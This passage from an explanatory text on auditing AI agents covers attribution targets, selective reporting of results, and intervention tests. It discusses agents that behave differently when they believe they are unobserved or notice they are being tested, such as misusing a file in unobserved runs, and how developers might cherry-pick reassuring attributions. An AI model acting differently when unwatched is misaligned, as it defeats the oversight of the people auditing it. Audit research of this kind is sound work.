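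| What caused the harm? | Expected harm after each step | Return to a step, change the decision and repeat the run many times | What led the agent to that decision, or who is to blame |
| What did training reward? | Difference between the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt | Rewrite a response to remove a property, then rewrite it again to restore the property | Whether the agent learned to produce what the reward favoured |

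After an accident, an auditor may need several rows in sequence. If the warehouse cart has hit someone, the auditor would first find the step where a different decision would have made contact much less likely. Explaining the policy at that step could then show whether the cart responded to the person. If it hardly did, the auditor would next ask whether its training gave it any reason to.

Attributions are easiest to over-read when the question is about observation. A large credit for a notice that all actions are logged is a good reason to test the agent without the notice, but a credit of zero doesn't justify skipping the test, as car C shows. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If an agent misuses a file in 2% of unobserved runs, there is a 13% chance that 100 such runs will show no misuse. The agent may also notice that the supposedly unobserved task is a test, so the auditor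 should vary more than one sign of observation.

An auditor can't rely on any single target in the table to identify an agent's goals. Action probabilities and value estimates can identify a goal only if the auditor can create situations where different goals lead to different actions.

### Choosing a target after seeing the results

Having many possible targets also lets a developer pick a convenient result. For the car that braked with low fuel, the pedestrian's credit was −4 for the value of braking and +12 for the difference between braking and going. A developer could truthfully report only the −4 and leave the impression that the car had failed to respond properly to pedestrians, or report only the +12 and avoid discussing the low fuel. Unlike the manipulated logits described earlier, this requires no change to the agent.

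The 2017 survey notes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may want different things. Someone who wants to win trust may prefer a convincing explanation to the true cause. But an auditor can also select a convincing explanation without meaning to mislead, for instance by trying targets until a map looks sensible.

Suppose that, under any one target, a worrying feature has a 20% chance of not appearing among the top three. If the results are independent, someone who tries six targets and reports the most reassuring one has a 74% chance of leaving the feature out. Attributions of the same decision are usually related, which lowers this figure, but the choices of foil, baseline and removal method provide many more chances to leave it out.

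One remedy is for the auditor to fix the target before computing any attributions, by writing down the question, target, foil, baseline and test, along with the result that would count as a failure. The Attribution Contract requires a clear statement of the target, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist begins with one, but an auditor could fill in either after seeing the results. Nguyen also leaves the choice of contract to the application. Bilodeau and colleagues put more weight on defining the task precisely, since an auditor can then look for a method that answers that question directly.

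A target fixed early may turn out to be the wrong choice, and an incident may raise questions that nobody anticipated, so it would be unwise to forbid later analyses. The auditor can add them and mark them as exploratory, so that readers know which results came from the original plan.

Reporting several targets makes selective reporting harder, provided that the report includes every attribution the auditor computed. It also reveals disagreements worth investigating. However, readers can miss the one alarming result in a long list, and averaging the credits would make no sense because their units differ. The report should state which question each target answers.

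Intervention tests are the strongest of the three remedies because they can expose a badly chosen target. If the auditor of the office agent had decided in advance to explain only the margin of complying over refusing, they would still have overlooked the logging notice. Running the agent without the notice would have exposed the mistake.

A developer could also choose tests selectively, for example by removing only features known to be harmless or by measuring a logit instead of the agent's actions. The auditor should therefore choose at least some tests independently of the developer and measure the behaviour that would cause the harm.
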